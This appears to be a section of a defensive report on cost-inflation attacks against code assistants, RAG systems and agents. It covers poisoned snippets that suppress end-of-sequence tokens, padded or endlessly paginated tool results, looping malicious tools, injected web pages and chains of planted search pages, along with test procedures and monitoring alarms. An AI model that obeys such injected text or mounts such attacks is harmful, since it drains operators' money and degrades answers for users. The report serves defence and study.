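The quality of the guess makes a large difference. This table gives the average output of DeepSeek-Coder, one of the models they tested, on two sets of programming tasks:

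| Query used to tune the string | RepoEval tokens | Odex tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 314 | 83 |
| None | 423 | 81 |
| Fragments of the snippet | 388 | 429 |
| Unrelated queries from the test set | 598 | 399 |
| Plausible query written by a model | 1,024 | 890 |

A string tuned without any query had no effect on Odex. An attacker who guesses wrong about what developers use a snippet for would probably also get a weaker effect.

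### Results on four models

RepoEval contains 373 tasks that require completing a function in an existing code repository, and Odex contains 945 shorter problems. Wang and colleagues used BM25, a retriever that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and gave each model up to 2,048 tokens of retrieved text. They ran four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024, on Nvidia A100 GPUs and limited output to 1,024 tokens. Each cell gives the result without the attack, then with it.

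| Model | Tasks | Output tokens | Latency (seconds) | GPU energy (kilojoules) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | RepoEval | 314 → 1,024 | 15.3 → 43.0 | 3.3 → 8.5 | 33.1% → 31.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | RepoEval | 457 → 995 | 22.2 → 41.1 | 5.5 → 8.2 | 29.9% → 28.4% |
| InternLM2 | RepoEval | 352 → 849 | 20.3 → 34.6 | 5.0 → 8.0 | 24.0% → 22.9% |
| Llama 3 | RepoEval | 331 → 722 | 16.3 → 39.4 | 4.0 → 8.1 | 27.0% → 26.4% |
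| DeepSeek-Coder | Odex | 83 → 890 | 3.9 → 36.0 | 0.7 → 8.1 | 31.5% → 31.1% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | Odex | 37 → 866 | 2.5 → 35.8 | 0.5 → 7.5 | 15.3% → 13.4% |
| InternLM2 | Odex | 86 → 997 | 10.1 → 40.6 | 2.4 → 8.9 | 17.5% → 16.1% |
| Llama 3 | Odex | 48 → 852 | 5.3 → 35.6 | 0.6 → 8.0 | 34.9% → 33.5% |

On RepoEval, the attack raised DeepSeek-Coder's latency by 182% and its energy use by 155%. The model passed four or five fewer of the 373 tasks.

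The paper's abstract gives much smaller increases, of "up to" 85% in latency and 49% in energy. These are CodeQwen's results on RepoEval, and 49% is the smallest energy increase in the table.

Wang and colleagues also tried a plain instruction in the developer's query to write long, detailed code. It was less effective, raising DeepSeek-Coder's output on RepoEval only to 452 tokens. Both terms in the score contributed to the attack's longer output, which averaged 562 tokens without the end-of-sequence term and 607 without the term for varied hidden states. Even random changes to the string, guided by neither term, produced 412 tokens. The paper has no comparable test without the limit on drift, so it is unclear how much that limit helps keep the code correct.

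These results assume that the system retrieves a poisoned snippet. The researchers planted one to three per query, designed so that at least one would be retrieved, and they give no separate retrieval rate. Adding a short string to a snippet probably changes its BM25 score very little, so the poisoned version should rank about as well as the original. But it can affect only the queries that would have retrieved the original anyway. To affect most of an assistant's queries, an attacker would have to poison much of the collection, which is easier for its publisher than for someone who contributes a few files.

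### What the extra tokens cost

Wang and colleagues measured energy with Nvidia's management software, which covers the GPU but not the CPU or the rest of the server, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

For DeepSeek-Coder on RepoEval, the attack added 710 tokens, 28 seconds and about 5,200 joules (1.4 watt-hours) per request. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the added electricity would cost roughly 0.02 cents, far less than the operator would lose from having the GPU occupied for longer. At the $10 per million output tokens used in earlier examples, the 710 tokens would cost 0.7 cents, less than a quarter of what an OverThink decoy added on GPT-5 in the FreshQA test.

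Energy use can rise faster than output length. *Towards Green AI* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) sampled GPU energy every tenth of a second while ten small models worked on programming tasks, and matched the samples to when each token appeared. Generating the output used more energy than reading the prompt, and each output token took more energy than the one before. Longer prompts also raised the energy per output token, by 1.3% to 51.8% depending on the model. An assistant that retrieves a lot of code may therefore use more energy on each unwanted token than one that retrieves little.

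### Strings tuned on another model

The main results assume that the attacker has the weights of the model the assistant uses. Wang and colleagues also tried each string on the other three models. This table shows the results for RepoEval:

| Target model | Tokens without attack | Tokens with its own string | Tokens with other models' strings | Energy change with other models' strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
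| DeepSeek-Coder | 314 | 1,024 | 601–616 | +24% to +38% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 457 | 995 | 608–624 | −35% to −5% |
| InternLM2 | 352 | 849 | 615–625 | −4% to +66% |
| Llama 3 | 331 | 722 | 625–647 | +10% to +55% |

Output still grew in every case, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0, and latency rose by 24% to 119%. On Odex, where normal outputs are very short, transferred strings made outputs 7 to 18 times as long, but pass rates fell by up to 6.3 percentage points.

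The paper says that transferred attacks raise latency and energy by at least 70%, but in four of the twelve RepoEval combinations, the model used less energy with the attack than without it, even though its output was longer. A longer output should take more energy on the same hardware, so these measurements are probably unreliable. The token counts are also oddly uniform, between 601 and 647 for every combination, and the paper doesn't explain why.

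Transfer matters most for assistants that run on commercial models, because an attacker can't compute gradients without the weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoopLLM* that strings tuned this way overfit the model they were made for. All four DrainCode models are also small and similar in design, so the transfer results are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a much larger model.

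### Why code models run on

Code models often write more than they need to, even without an attack. *When to Stop?* (2024) found that all five models it examined kept going after the requested function in 59% to 100% of cases. They added further functions, test code or repeated comments. The paper attributes this mainly to training on whole files, in which one function usually follows another. *Babbling Suppression* (2026) found that models given short programming problems usually finished a correct solution by about the 100th token and tended to add unneeded material afterwards. Three of the ten models that Solovyeva and Castor tested behaved this way, and stopping the excess output cut energy use by 44% to 89% without reducing accuracy.

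DrainCode seems to strengthen this tendency. In an example from the paper, the first two lines complete the function correctly and the rest is unnecessary. The tests still pass because the extra functions never run.

The habit may also explain why DrainCode did better than similar attacks on chatbots. Completing unfinished code is closer to continuing a text than to answering a question. Li and colleagues found that an attacker's text affects the end-of-sequence token less as the output gets longer. When they tried two earlier methods of suppressing the token on 12 chat models, LLMEffiChecker drove 8% to 32% of outputs to the maximum length, and Engorgio only 1% to 10%. But when they asked two of the models to continue a text instead of answering a question, Engorgio succeeded 74% and 82% of the time, and ordinary text also led to maximum-length outputs 26% and 54% of the time.

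Random sampling also makes the attack harder. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can produce many different outputs from the same prompt, and that one unexpected token can divert the text from what the attacker planned. Its attack tries to make the model express self-doubt from its first few words, which gives the attacker a much shorter target. The paper mentions polluted code repositories as a possible route, but its attack places the text before the user's prompt, so the effect through retrieval is unknown.

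### The output limit sets the multiple

DeepSeek-Coder averaged 1,023.9 tokens on RepoEval, so almost every output reached the 1,024-token limit. In a further test without retrieval, five of six averages were exactly 1,024. When the researchers doubled the limit, the RepoEval average rose to 1,846.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, note that when an attack reaches the output limit, the reported multiple is mostly that limit divided by the normal output length. DeepSeek-Coder's output grew 3.3-fold on RepoEval and 10.7-fold on Odex, although the attacked outputs were slightly shorter on Odex. Much of this difference comes from the shorter normal outputs on Odex.

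An operator can therefore estimate the worst case from its own settings. If an assistant normally writes 300 tokens and the host allows 8,000, a string that always made the model generate up to the limit would raise output about 27-fold and add 7.7 cents per request at $10 per million tokens. Li and colleagues' findings on longer outputs make it less certain that the string would keep a model generating for that long.

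### What a developer would see

DrainCode keeps the answer correct but leaves visible signs. A developer who asks for one function and receives several more has reason to complain or stop the model early, though they might not suspect an attack, because ordinary models do the same thing. Anyone who opens the snippet will see the attack string as a jumble of unrelated words and symbols, but the automatic filters that the researchers tried mostly missed it.

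Wang and colleagues asked three experienced programmers to rate samples of the code from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Readability scores barely changed. The verbosity score, on which higher seems to mean more concise, fell from 4.43 to 4.13 on RepoEval and from 4.63 to 4.11 on Odex. These are small drops for outputs that were several times as long. However, the programmers rated finished samples, so their scores don't reflect the effect of waiting 43 seconds for a completion while working.

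A finished product could hide some signs of the attack. If an editor shows only the first complete function, the developer sees a normal answer, but the operator still pays for the remaining output unless the host also stops the model at that point.

### Newer coding assistants

There is little evidence on how DrainCode's strings would affect a current assistant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the same gap across the field in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*. They report that most methods need the model's weights and that few studies compare one generation of models with the next. The attacks tested on newer assistants produce extra tokens in other ways, mainly by giving the assistant more to do.

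*GitInject* (2026) examines a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub and reads pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A pull request with the longest description GitHub allows adds about 22,100 input tokens, and a reply that follows the instructions in the description can fill a 32,000-token output limit. At Claude Opus 4.7 prices, the project's owner would pay $1.11 per pull request, partly because the host resends the conversation to the model at every step. The attacker's text reaches the model directly, so it doesn't have to rank highly in a search.

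Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SkillBloat*, rewrote skill files so that coding agents would carry out needless checks, retries and reports. They tested 50 tasks on Claude Code with two GLM models and on Codex with GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5. Total token use rose by an average of 5.4 to 10.1 times, and the agents still completed 80% to 92% of the tasks. Within each pair, token use rose less for the stronger model.

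These averages are for the most expensive of about 20 poisoned versions of each skill, so a typical version would raise costs less. Total cost also grew less than the averages suggest. For GPT-5.5, the cost of all 50 tasks rose by a factor of 3.5, from $133 to $464, while the average of the individual ratios was 6.0. The attack still added $6.62 per task, compared with less than a cent for DrainCode on DeepSeek-Coder, because the agents ran more commands and edited more files instead of writing one long answer. But an agent is supposed to follow its skill files, so the same instructions in a retrieved snippet would probably have less effect.

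## Search agents that keep retrieving and rereading

The coding agents in the last section became expensive partly because the host sent the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Search agents have the same problem. When the model asks for a search, the host runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model rereads the whole conversation on the next call. A search or tool result that stays in the conversation is called a retained result, and the operator pays for it again on every later call.

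### How input grows with the number of calls

Let *P* be the number of tokens in the first prompt, *T* the size of each result and *N* the number of model calls. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T and the third reads P + 2T. The total over all the calls is

total input = N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. The table uses a first prompt of 2,000 tokens, results of 1,000 tokens, and the earlier price of $2 per million input tokens.

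| Model calls | Input if the host keeps only the latest result | Input if the host keeps every result | Cost of keeping every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 1.8 cents |
| 10 | 29,000 | 65,000 | 13 cents |
| 20 | 59,000 | 230,000 | 46 cents |

Ten calls read about seven times as many tokens as three, and more than half of those tokens are old results.

A large result also costs more if it arrives early. In a session of ten calls, the model reads a result nine times if it arrives after the first call, but only once if it arrives after the ninth. An extra 5,000 tokens would add 9 cents in the first case and 1 cent in the second.

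In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues checked this on GPT-5.5 with a document search that took four model calls. When they added about 400 tokens of padding to only the first result, the model read about 400 extra tokens in each of the three later calls. When they padded every result, the excess grew over those calls from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The model completed the task in all eight sessions, but they discarded the token counts from two because of unexplained jumps. The evidence is therefore thin, though it fits the formula closely.

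A model that works in steps also rereads earlier results in normal use. In another of their tests, ordinary four-call sessions cost about 1.6 to 1.7 times as much as they would have without this rereading. The host can't delete all earlier results, because later calls often need them.

### A service that always has another page

An attacker can raise the cost of a session by enlarging the retained results, lengthening the output or adding calls. In the ten-call example, doubling the size of the results would add 9 cents. Making the model write an extra 1,000 tokens in each call would add 10 cents at $10 per million output tokens, and up to 9 cents more if the host keeps that text too. Doubling the number of calls would add 33 cents.

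Suppose an agent has to find one report, and an attacker controls the document service it searches. The service returns a page of partial matches and a note that the next page has more. The host adds this page to the conversation, and the model reads it and requests page two. Page two has more partial matches and a note about page three.

Real services also split results into pages, so each reply looks normal. But the attacker's service never runs out of pages, so the session continues until the model stops requesting them or the host ends it. The attacker can also pad each page to make the retained results larger, or ask for a detailed summary to lengthen the output.

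This kind of attack can affect retrieval directly, because the compromised service may be the one that supplies a RAG system's documents.

### What the attacks cost on six model families

Zhang and colleagues built six versions of the attack and compared them with normal sessions. Their main set has 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B. The dollar figures come from a larger set of 256 sessions, 78 of which ran on models with a listed price.

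| What the service does | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |
| Pads every result | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 |
| Pads results in changing formats | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 |
| Starts small, then pads heavily | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
| Makes results longer on a fixed schedule | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 |
| Sends the model from one tool to another | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 |
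| Asks for long output | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 |

The average attacked session cost 82 cents. The remote search service in the earlier ranking of sources reached 12,000 queries a day. If each query started an agent session that cost 81 cents more than normal, the loss would be about $9,700 a day.

The normal sessions are a weak comparison, because there were only nine of them and they involved a different task. Legitimate work can cost much more than 2.5 cents. In a later test in the same paper, ten-step jobs over long files averaged about 10 to 11 cents. The most expensive attacked session would still have cost roughly 30 times that.

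### Testing the 14,293-fold increase

The paper's abstract reports that a session's total input reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. This figure doesn't compare an attacked session with a normal one. Any session with several calls reads more than its first call did, even when nobody is attacking it. Dividing the earlier formula by P gives the same measure:

N + (T / P) × N(N − 1)/2

A short first prompt can make the increase look enormous. The ordinary ten-call session in the example scores 32.5, but with a first prompt of 50 tokens it would score 910, even though its total input would be lower.

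Normal sessions in the study scored as high as 209. The next table gives each model's median score with normal results and with padding in every result.

| Model | Normal session | Padding in every result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 834 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 107 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 |

The 14,293-fold figure came from a session on Mistral Large and was more than three times that model's median. The same attack had no visible effect on Llama because every session ended within two turns. Versions that started with smaller results made Llama's sessions last longer and reached much higher scores.

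Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which every session, attacked or normal, had four turns and completed the task. Padding every result raised the cost by 25% on one provider and 31% on the other. Results that grew on a schedule raised it by 19% and 24%. The version that started small cost the same as a normal session on one provider and 12% less on the other.

The four-turn test fixes the number of turns, so it measures only the effect of larger results, while the dollar costs in the first table also include extra turns. An agent that stops after four turns would therefore lose little to this attack, but one with no limit could lose dollars per session. The researchers' other results support this explanation. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, total input rose with the number of turns (rank correlation 0.79). Cutting recorded sessions to their first two to four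 turns shrank the gap between the more and less affected models from about fourfold to 1.5-fold.

### Making the model write more in each call

A malicious tool can also make the model write a long request every time it calls the tool. *Beyond Max Tokens* tests this with a tool server that withholds the correct result until the model has made several calls, each containing long, useless text. The agent can then finish the task. This attack applies to tool use in general and doesn't require the attacker to get a document retrieved.

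The experiments used six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, and 464 queries from two standard sets of tool-use tasks. The baseline was the same tool without the malicious changes. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, whose average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest was 65-fold, for Seed 32B, but its output under attack was longer, rising from 1,298 tokens to 85,037. Across all the models and tasks, output under attack was between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens, which costs 57 to 90 cents per query at $10 per million tokens.

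The paper describes the 658-fold figure as an increase in cost, but the figure counts only output tokens. Rereading could add a lot to the bill. If a model writes 60,000 tokens over six equal tool calls and the host keeps them all, the model rereads a total of 210,000 tokens in later calls. At the example prices, that would add 42 cents to the 60 cents for output.

The agents usually still completed the task. Depending on the model and task set, the attack worked and the agent answered correctly in 76% to 96% of cases, compared with 84% to 100% correct answers without the attack. The attack also cut the speed of other users' normal workload on the same hardware by about half. A hand-written version, without the automated search that refined the tool's wording, still produced 33,000 to 71,000 tokens, so the attack can have a large effect without much optimization.

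All of this took place in a simulator with ready-made tool results. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and found that a working agent has other ways to produce long text. The researchers hid the attack in a skill file that required the model to submit a long list of numbers several times, with up to 2,000 numbers each time.

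Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out some of the numbers at first, then used a script to generate them, so its output never exceeded 1,273 tokens. Its input still rose sharply because it reread the conversation at every extra step. DeepSeek V4 Flash switched to a script early on. The table gives the range over three versions of the attack, with costs at full list prices.

| Model | Input for a normal request | Input with the skill | Normal cost | Cost with the skill |
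|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363–218,697 | 1.9 cents | 8–29 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991–154,844 | 0.8 cents | 2.1–2.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354–310,394 | 19 cents | 74–101 cents |

The increase in input ranged from 2.7 to 16.4 times. The highest figure is uncertain because a single Gemini run compared with its own matched baseline showed an increase of only 8.9 times. Claude's most expensive run, in the most demanding version, visibly failed to return the expected result.

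Discounts for cached input would reduce these bills. About 90% of Gemini's input came from the cache, both with and without the attack. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the most expensive Gemini run would cost about 6 cents instead of 29. That would still be 11 times the cost of a normal request with the same discount.

### Loops that add more calls

An attack can also make an agent loop without making any single step unusually long. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, wrote 14 tools that do this. Some ask the model to repeat a check, others send it back to an earlier stage of the work, and the rest add side tasks. The researchers added these tools to an agent's normal set and compared its token use with and without them.

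The well-known 142-fold increase in token use comes from Qwen-Code, a coding assistant, on seven programming problems. With the MiniMax M2 model, average use rose from 45,900 tokens per problem to 6.5 million. GLM-4.6 had a smaller increase, 101-fold, but used more tokens, averaging 33.8 million. At $2 per million tokens, before any cache discount, each problem would cost about $68 with GLM-4.6 and $13 with MiniMax M2.

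These conditions were close to the worst case, because malicious tools made up 14 of the 58 available and the host allowed up to 1,000 turns. Some runs exhausted their budget without producing an answer. A simpler agent, choosing from 100 normal tools and the 14 malicious ones, used at most 14.6 times its normal number of tokens.

Accuracy on difficult science questions barely changed, but three models fell below 10% on a set of programming tasks, a drop users would notice. A method that shortens reasoning by suppressing words such as "wait" didn't prevent the loops. One model still used 15 times its normal number of tokens with it, because the increase came from repeated calls and not from long reasoning in any one of them.

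Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested a more direct way to add rounds. A coding agent tries to fix a failing test, but the attacker controls the backend service that the test calls. The service returns an error message with instructions to rebuild a cache and retry a set number of times. Each retry returns the same message. The agent had no step limit in this experiment.

| Model | Tokens without the attack | Tokens with 50 retries | Tokens with 100 retries | Growth from 50 to 100 |
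|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5,500 | 1.23 million | 2.7 million | 2.2 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6,200 | 1.46 million | 3.5 million | 2.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,100 | 1.60 million | 4.0 million | 2.5 times |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3,700 | 1.88 million | 4.9 million | 2.6 times |
| Codestral 2508 | 9,500 | 13.2 million | 45.0 million | 3.4 times |

The last column shows the effect of rereading. Doubling the retries would double the token count if each retry used the same number of tokens, and would quadruple it if nearly all the tokens came from rereading old results. All five models fall in between, and Codestral comes closest to quadrupling.

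With 100 retries, the increases range from 491 to 4,755 times. These numbers are a poor measure of how vulnerable each model is, because the attacker chooses the number of retries. The averages also leave out runs in which the model refused to continue. GPT-5.4 mini completed all 100 retries in only 53% of trials on this task, while the other models did so in 87% to 100%. The attack also worked in finished products, in 47% of trials on Codex and 80% on Claude Code.

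Lee et al. and Fu et al. studied tools and services, not retrieved documents. Agents normally act on error messages from programs they are testing, so the same instruction on a web page would probably have less effect. Fu et al. found this kind of difference with three other attacks. GPT-5.4 mini followed identical instructions in 93% of trials when they arrived as an error message, but in only 9% when they were in a project document.

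### Web pages that slow an agent down

An ordinary web page can also affect an agent for many steps, because the page stays in the conversation after the agent reads it. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage attack that uses this. First, a short piece of injected text makes the agent open a page that the attacker controls. That page contains a laborious problem and instructions that encourage long reasoning in later steps too. The model rereads those instructions on every call, so one visit can slow down the rest of the task.

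They tested shopping, email and computer-administration agents, and compared each with the same agent under no attack. These are the results for shopping:

| Model | Time without the attack | Time with the attack | Increase in reasoning tokens | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 seconds | 170 seconds | 5.1 times | 92% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 seconds | 325 seconds | 9.7 times | 95% → 96% |
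| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 seconds | 310 seconds | 9.1 times | 96% → 96% |

The increases count only the reasoning that the agent displays, not any hidden reasoning. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

These delays occur only if the agent opens the page. When the attacker had no access to the model's weights, text injected into material the agent read made it open the page in 42% to 58% of attempts. With access, the rate rose to 91–95%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the injected text worked 58% of the time for shopping, and the page's contents then took effect 82% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest multiplying these rates to estimate overall success, which gives about 48%.

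OTora is closer to a retrieval attack than the tool attacks are, because the text that causes the extra computation is on a web page. But separate injected text directs the agent straight to that page, so the page doesn't have to rank well in a search. The attacker still has to get this injected text to the agent, for example through an email or a page the agent already reads.

### Planted pages that lead from one search to the next

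An attacker can also plant several pages, each prompting the search that finds the next. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two open search-agent frameworks, ReAct and WebThinker. The first page matches a search the agent is likely to make, but it redefines the subject and recommends a new search for an invented name. No genuine page mentions that name, so the attacker's next page has no competition. That page recommends another search, and the last page in the chain supplies a false answer.

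The agent gave the attacker's answer to between 23% and 78% of questions, depending on the model and question set. A longer chain often worked better. With QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 19% of questions with no intermediate pages and 51% with three, but only 31% with four.

The attacker doesn't need to see the agent's reasoning, though it helps. When the researchers hid the agent's intermediate steps, the attack still succeeded on 23% to 38% of questions. However, they assumed that the search system had indexed the planted pages, and they placed the agent's search terms at the start of the first page. On the live web, that page would have to compete with genuine ones.

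This attack targets retrieval itself, and each extra search also adds a model call and a result that stays in the prompt. Choi and colleagues designed the attack to produce wrong answers, however, and their main results give no token counts, but the earlier formula allows a rough estimate. An agent that goes from the first page through three intermediate pages to the last, then answers, makes six model calls. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each result adds 1,000, the agent reads 27,000 tokens in total, three times as many as in a three-call session. That would raise the input cost from 1.8 to 5.4 cents.

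An attacker who wanted only to raise costs could leave out the false answer and let the agent return to the original question. But the detour itself can still cause wrong answers. When Choi and colleagues removed the last page, Qwen2.5 32B still answered only 24% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 68% without an attack. QwQ-32B fell less, from 71% to 61%. A chain of pages might therefore ruin the answers of some agents but not others.

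Planted pages can also shorten a search. In the study of contradictory evidence described earlier, false business reports led GPT-5.4 to search less because they offered a ready answer. An attacker who wants more searches has to plant pages that don't settle the question.

Deep-research products, such as those in ChatGPT and Gemini, also search many times before they write a report. Neither KidnapRAG nor OTora measured the cost of this kind of steering in these products. A long session could be expensive even if the planted page didn't steer the agent. If a session had 50 model calls and the host kept every page in full, the model would read a page from the first search 49 times. Padding that page with 5,000 tokens would then add 245,000 input tokens, or 49 cents before any cache discount.

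## Testing for cost inflation and spotting it in production

Published tests give a rough idea of the damage an attack could do, but most used older models and none used the operator's own documents and settings. A page that adds half a dollar to a long research session on one system may never reach the model on another. An operator can plant test documents in a private copy of its own system and measure how much they add to its costs.

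### A test procedure

1. Set up a staging copy with the full document collection and the same model and settings as the live system. Give it a separate account with a spending cap, and switch off any semantic cache, so that repeated queries run in full.
2. Draw about 100 real queries from the logs and remove personal details. Include easy and hard questions, and some that retrieve text from sources outsiders can write to.
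3. Write a test document and a control document for each query. The test document contains something that might cause extra work, such as a figure that conflicts with the genuine sources or a laborious exercise. The control has the same subject and length but nothing of that kind. Neither should contain instructions that could affect real data or outside services.
4. Build three indexes: the original collection, the collection with the controls, and the collection with the test documents. Run every query about five times on each. Alternate between the indexes, so that a busy hour at the model provider doesn't slow only one of them.
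5. For each run, record whether the system retrieved the planted document and whether it reached the model. Also record the input, reasoning and answer tokens for every model call, the number of calls, the time taken, the cost, and whether the answer was correct and free of odd material.

This comes to 1,500 runs. At the earlier prices of 2.45 cents for a normal query and 9 cents for an inflated one, the runs would cost about $70 if every test document worked.

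The test has to cover the whole pipeline because each stage can weaken or strengthen an attack. Yin and colleagues first placed attack text directly among the ten candidates in their shopping system. Adding a reranker raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because the reranker moved many of the attacked products up the list. Passing only the top five to the generator then lowered the rate by 4.6 points.

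A shorter test that pastes the document straight into the prompt is still useful for comparison. If costs rise in that test but not in the full one, only retrieval and reranking are protecting the system, and a better-targeted document might get past them.

The staging copy also needs the full collection. Zhang and colleagues found in their benchmark that poisoning works less well when a collection has many texts with the correct answer, so a test on a small sample could greatly overstate the danger.

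### Choosing a baseline and statistics

Any new document can change the cost of a query by displacing another document and altering the length of the prompt. The control documents show how large this ordinary effect is, so the operator should compare the test documents mainly with the controls, and use the original collection to check that the controls themselves add little cost.

The operator should report added tokens as well as ratios, since a small baseline can inflate a ratio, as in many published tests.

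Averages can hide how an attack behaves. Suppose every run normally produces 1,000 output tokens. One attack adds 700 tokens to every run, and another adds 7,000 to one run in ten:

| | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 700 extra tokens in every run | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 7,000 extra tokens in one run in ten | 1,700 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

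The two attacks cost the same, but the occasional one would cause much longer delays for a few users and would not show up in the median.

Extremely long outputs also occur without an attack. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 produced 870,000 output tokens on one benchmark, compared with 48,000 for the reasoning version. The paper suggests a malfunction, such as an endless loop, and excludes both versions from its averages for that benchmark. An operator should keep such runs in its data because it pays for them, but check whether they also happen with the control documents.

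Tests need repeated runs because the same model can use very different amounts of reasoning on the same question. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) compares models over 30 runs and finds that their results overlap so much that a single run of each could reverse their ranking. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the cost of a coding task typically varied by a factor of about 1.34 between runs. The variation grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so detecting the same number of added tokens takes more runs on expensive tasks.

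Suppose the output for one query has a standard deviation of 500 tokens. With *r* runs under each of two conditions, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

500 × √(2/r)

The uncertainty in the measured increase for one query is 707 tokens with one run and 316 with five. Averaging over 100 queries with five runs each reduces it to about 32. Five runs per query are therefore enough to detect a moderate increase across the whole set, but not an increase of a few hundred tokens on one query.

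### What a pass would mean

The operator should set its limits before the test. It might allow an average increase of half a cent per query and no run above 20 cents, and require answers to be as accurate as they were with the controls. Runs that hit a timeout or the spending cap must stay in the results, since leaving them out would remove the most expensive cases.

Passing a cost inflation test is stronger evidence that a system resists these attacks if the system retrieved the test documents and passed them to the model. If it never retrieved them, an attacker who put more effort into getting documents retrieved might still succeed.

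If *n* independent tests find no problem, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A clean result on 100 queries is compatible with a problem on about 3% of similar queries. It also provides little evidence about kinds of document that the operator didn't test, and a new model, prompt or retriever requires a new test.

### Signals in live traffic

In production there is no control document, so the operator has to compare each request with similar past requests. Three signals are especially useful:

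- **Reasoning out of line with the question.** Five thousand reasoning tokens are normal for a tax calculation but suspicious for a question about opening hours.
- **Extra rounds.** An agent may repeat a search, keep asking for another page, or send a prompt that grows unusually fast from one call to the next.
- **Slow requests with a document in common.** Users who ask different questions but retrieve the same page should not all have unusually long waits.

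The host can check these signals only if it logs the tokens used in each model call and the documents that the call included.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues tested an alarm for unusual prompt growth, which went off in 2 of 1,050 normal runs. A revised version removed both false alarms and stopped six kinds of attack after an average of 2.33 turns, by which time about 5% of the attack had got through. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also caused no false alarms but took 4.67 turns and let 26% through. The researchers revised the alarm after seeing the two false alarms, so the lack of false alarms on those same runs is probably optimistic.

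Reading the text of requests and answers is a poor substitute for counting tokens. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) tested user prompts written to cause long reasoning on Qwen3-32B. A check for improbable wording, combined with a language model that judged the inputs and outputs, caught only 1.6% of them. The same combination caught every Engorgio prompt, whose strange wording is much easier to spot. The paper did not test retrieved documents, but a plausible document would probably be just as hard to detect.

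Slow, modest inflation is hard to detect because token use varies so much among genuine queries. Suppose a service uses 800 output tokens on a typical query but more than 8,000 on the hardest 1%. An alarm set at 8,000 would miss an attack that raised ordinary queries from 800 to 3,800. At $10 per million output tokens, an attack affecting 6,000 queries a day would add $180 a day to the bill.

Li and colleagues argue that an attack like OTora can stay within normal variation by adding a little work to each step over a longer session. Tighter thresholds would catch more of these attacks but would also interrupt more legitimate work. Li and colleagues didn't test a monitor, but their argument is convincing because attacked queries overlap with hard ones. Comparing a request with similar questions reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it.

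### How many alerts are correct

Even an accurate alarm can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of attacked queries and flags 1% of normal ones. If *p* is the share of queries under attack, the share of alerts that are correct is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))

For a service with 100,000 queries a day, this gives:

| Share of queries attacked | Attacked queries | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
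|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

At the lower attack rate, staff would investigate more than 100 requests for each real attack. To make half the alerts correct, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%.

Published false-alarm rates may not apply to ordinary traffic. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an earlier measurement that used attacked sessions in which the defense had worked. On normal sessions, the detector flagged the agent every time it looked something up in memory before sending an email, which several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, routinely did.

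Small tests can also understate the false alarm rate. The growth alarm described above raised no false alarms in its main set of 210 normal runs. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a rate as high as 1.4%, or about 1,400 false alarms in 100,000 sessions. An operator should measure the rate on a large sample of its own traffic before deciding whether its staff can handle the alerts.

### Grouping alerts by document

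A poisoned document affects many of the queries that retrieve it, while most false alarms are spread across many documents. Counting alerts by document therefore makes a rare attack much easier to find.

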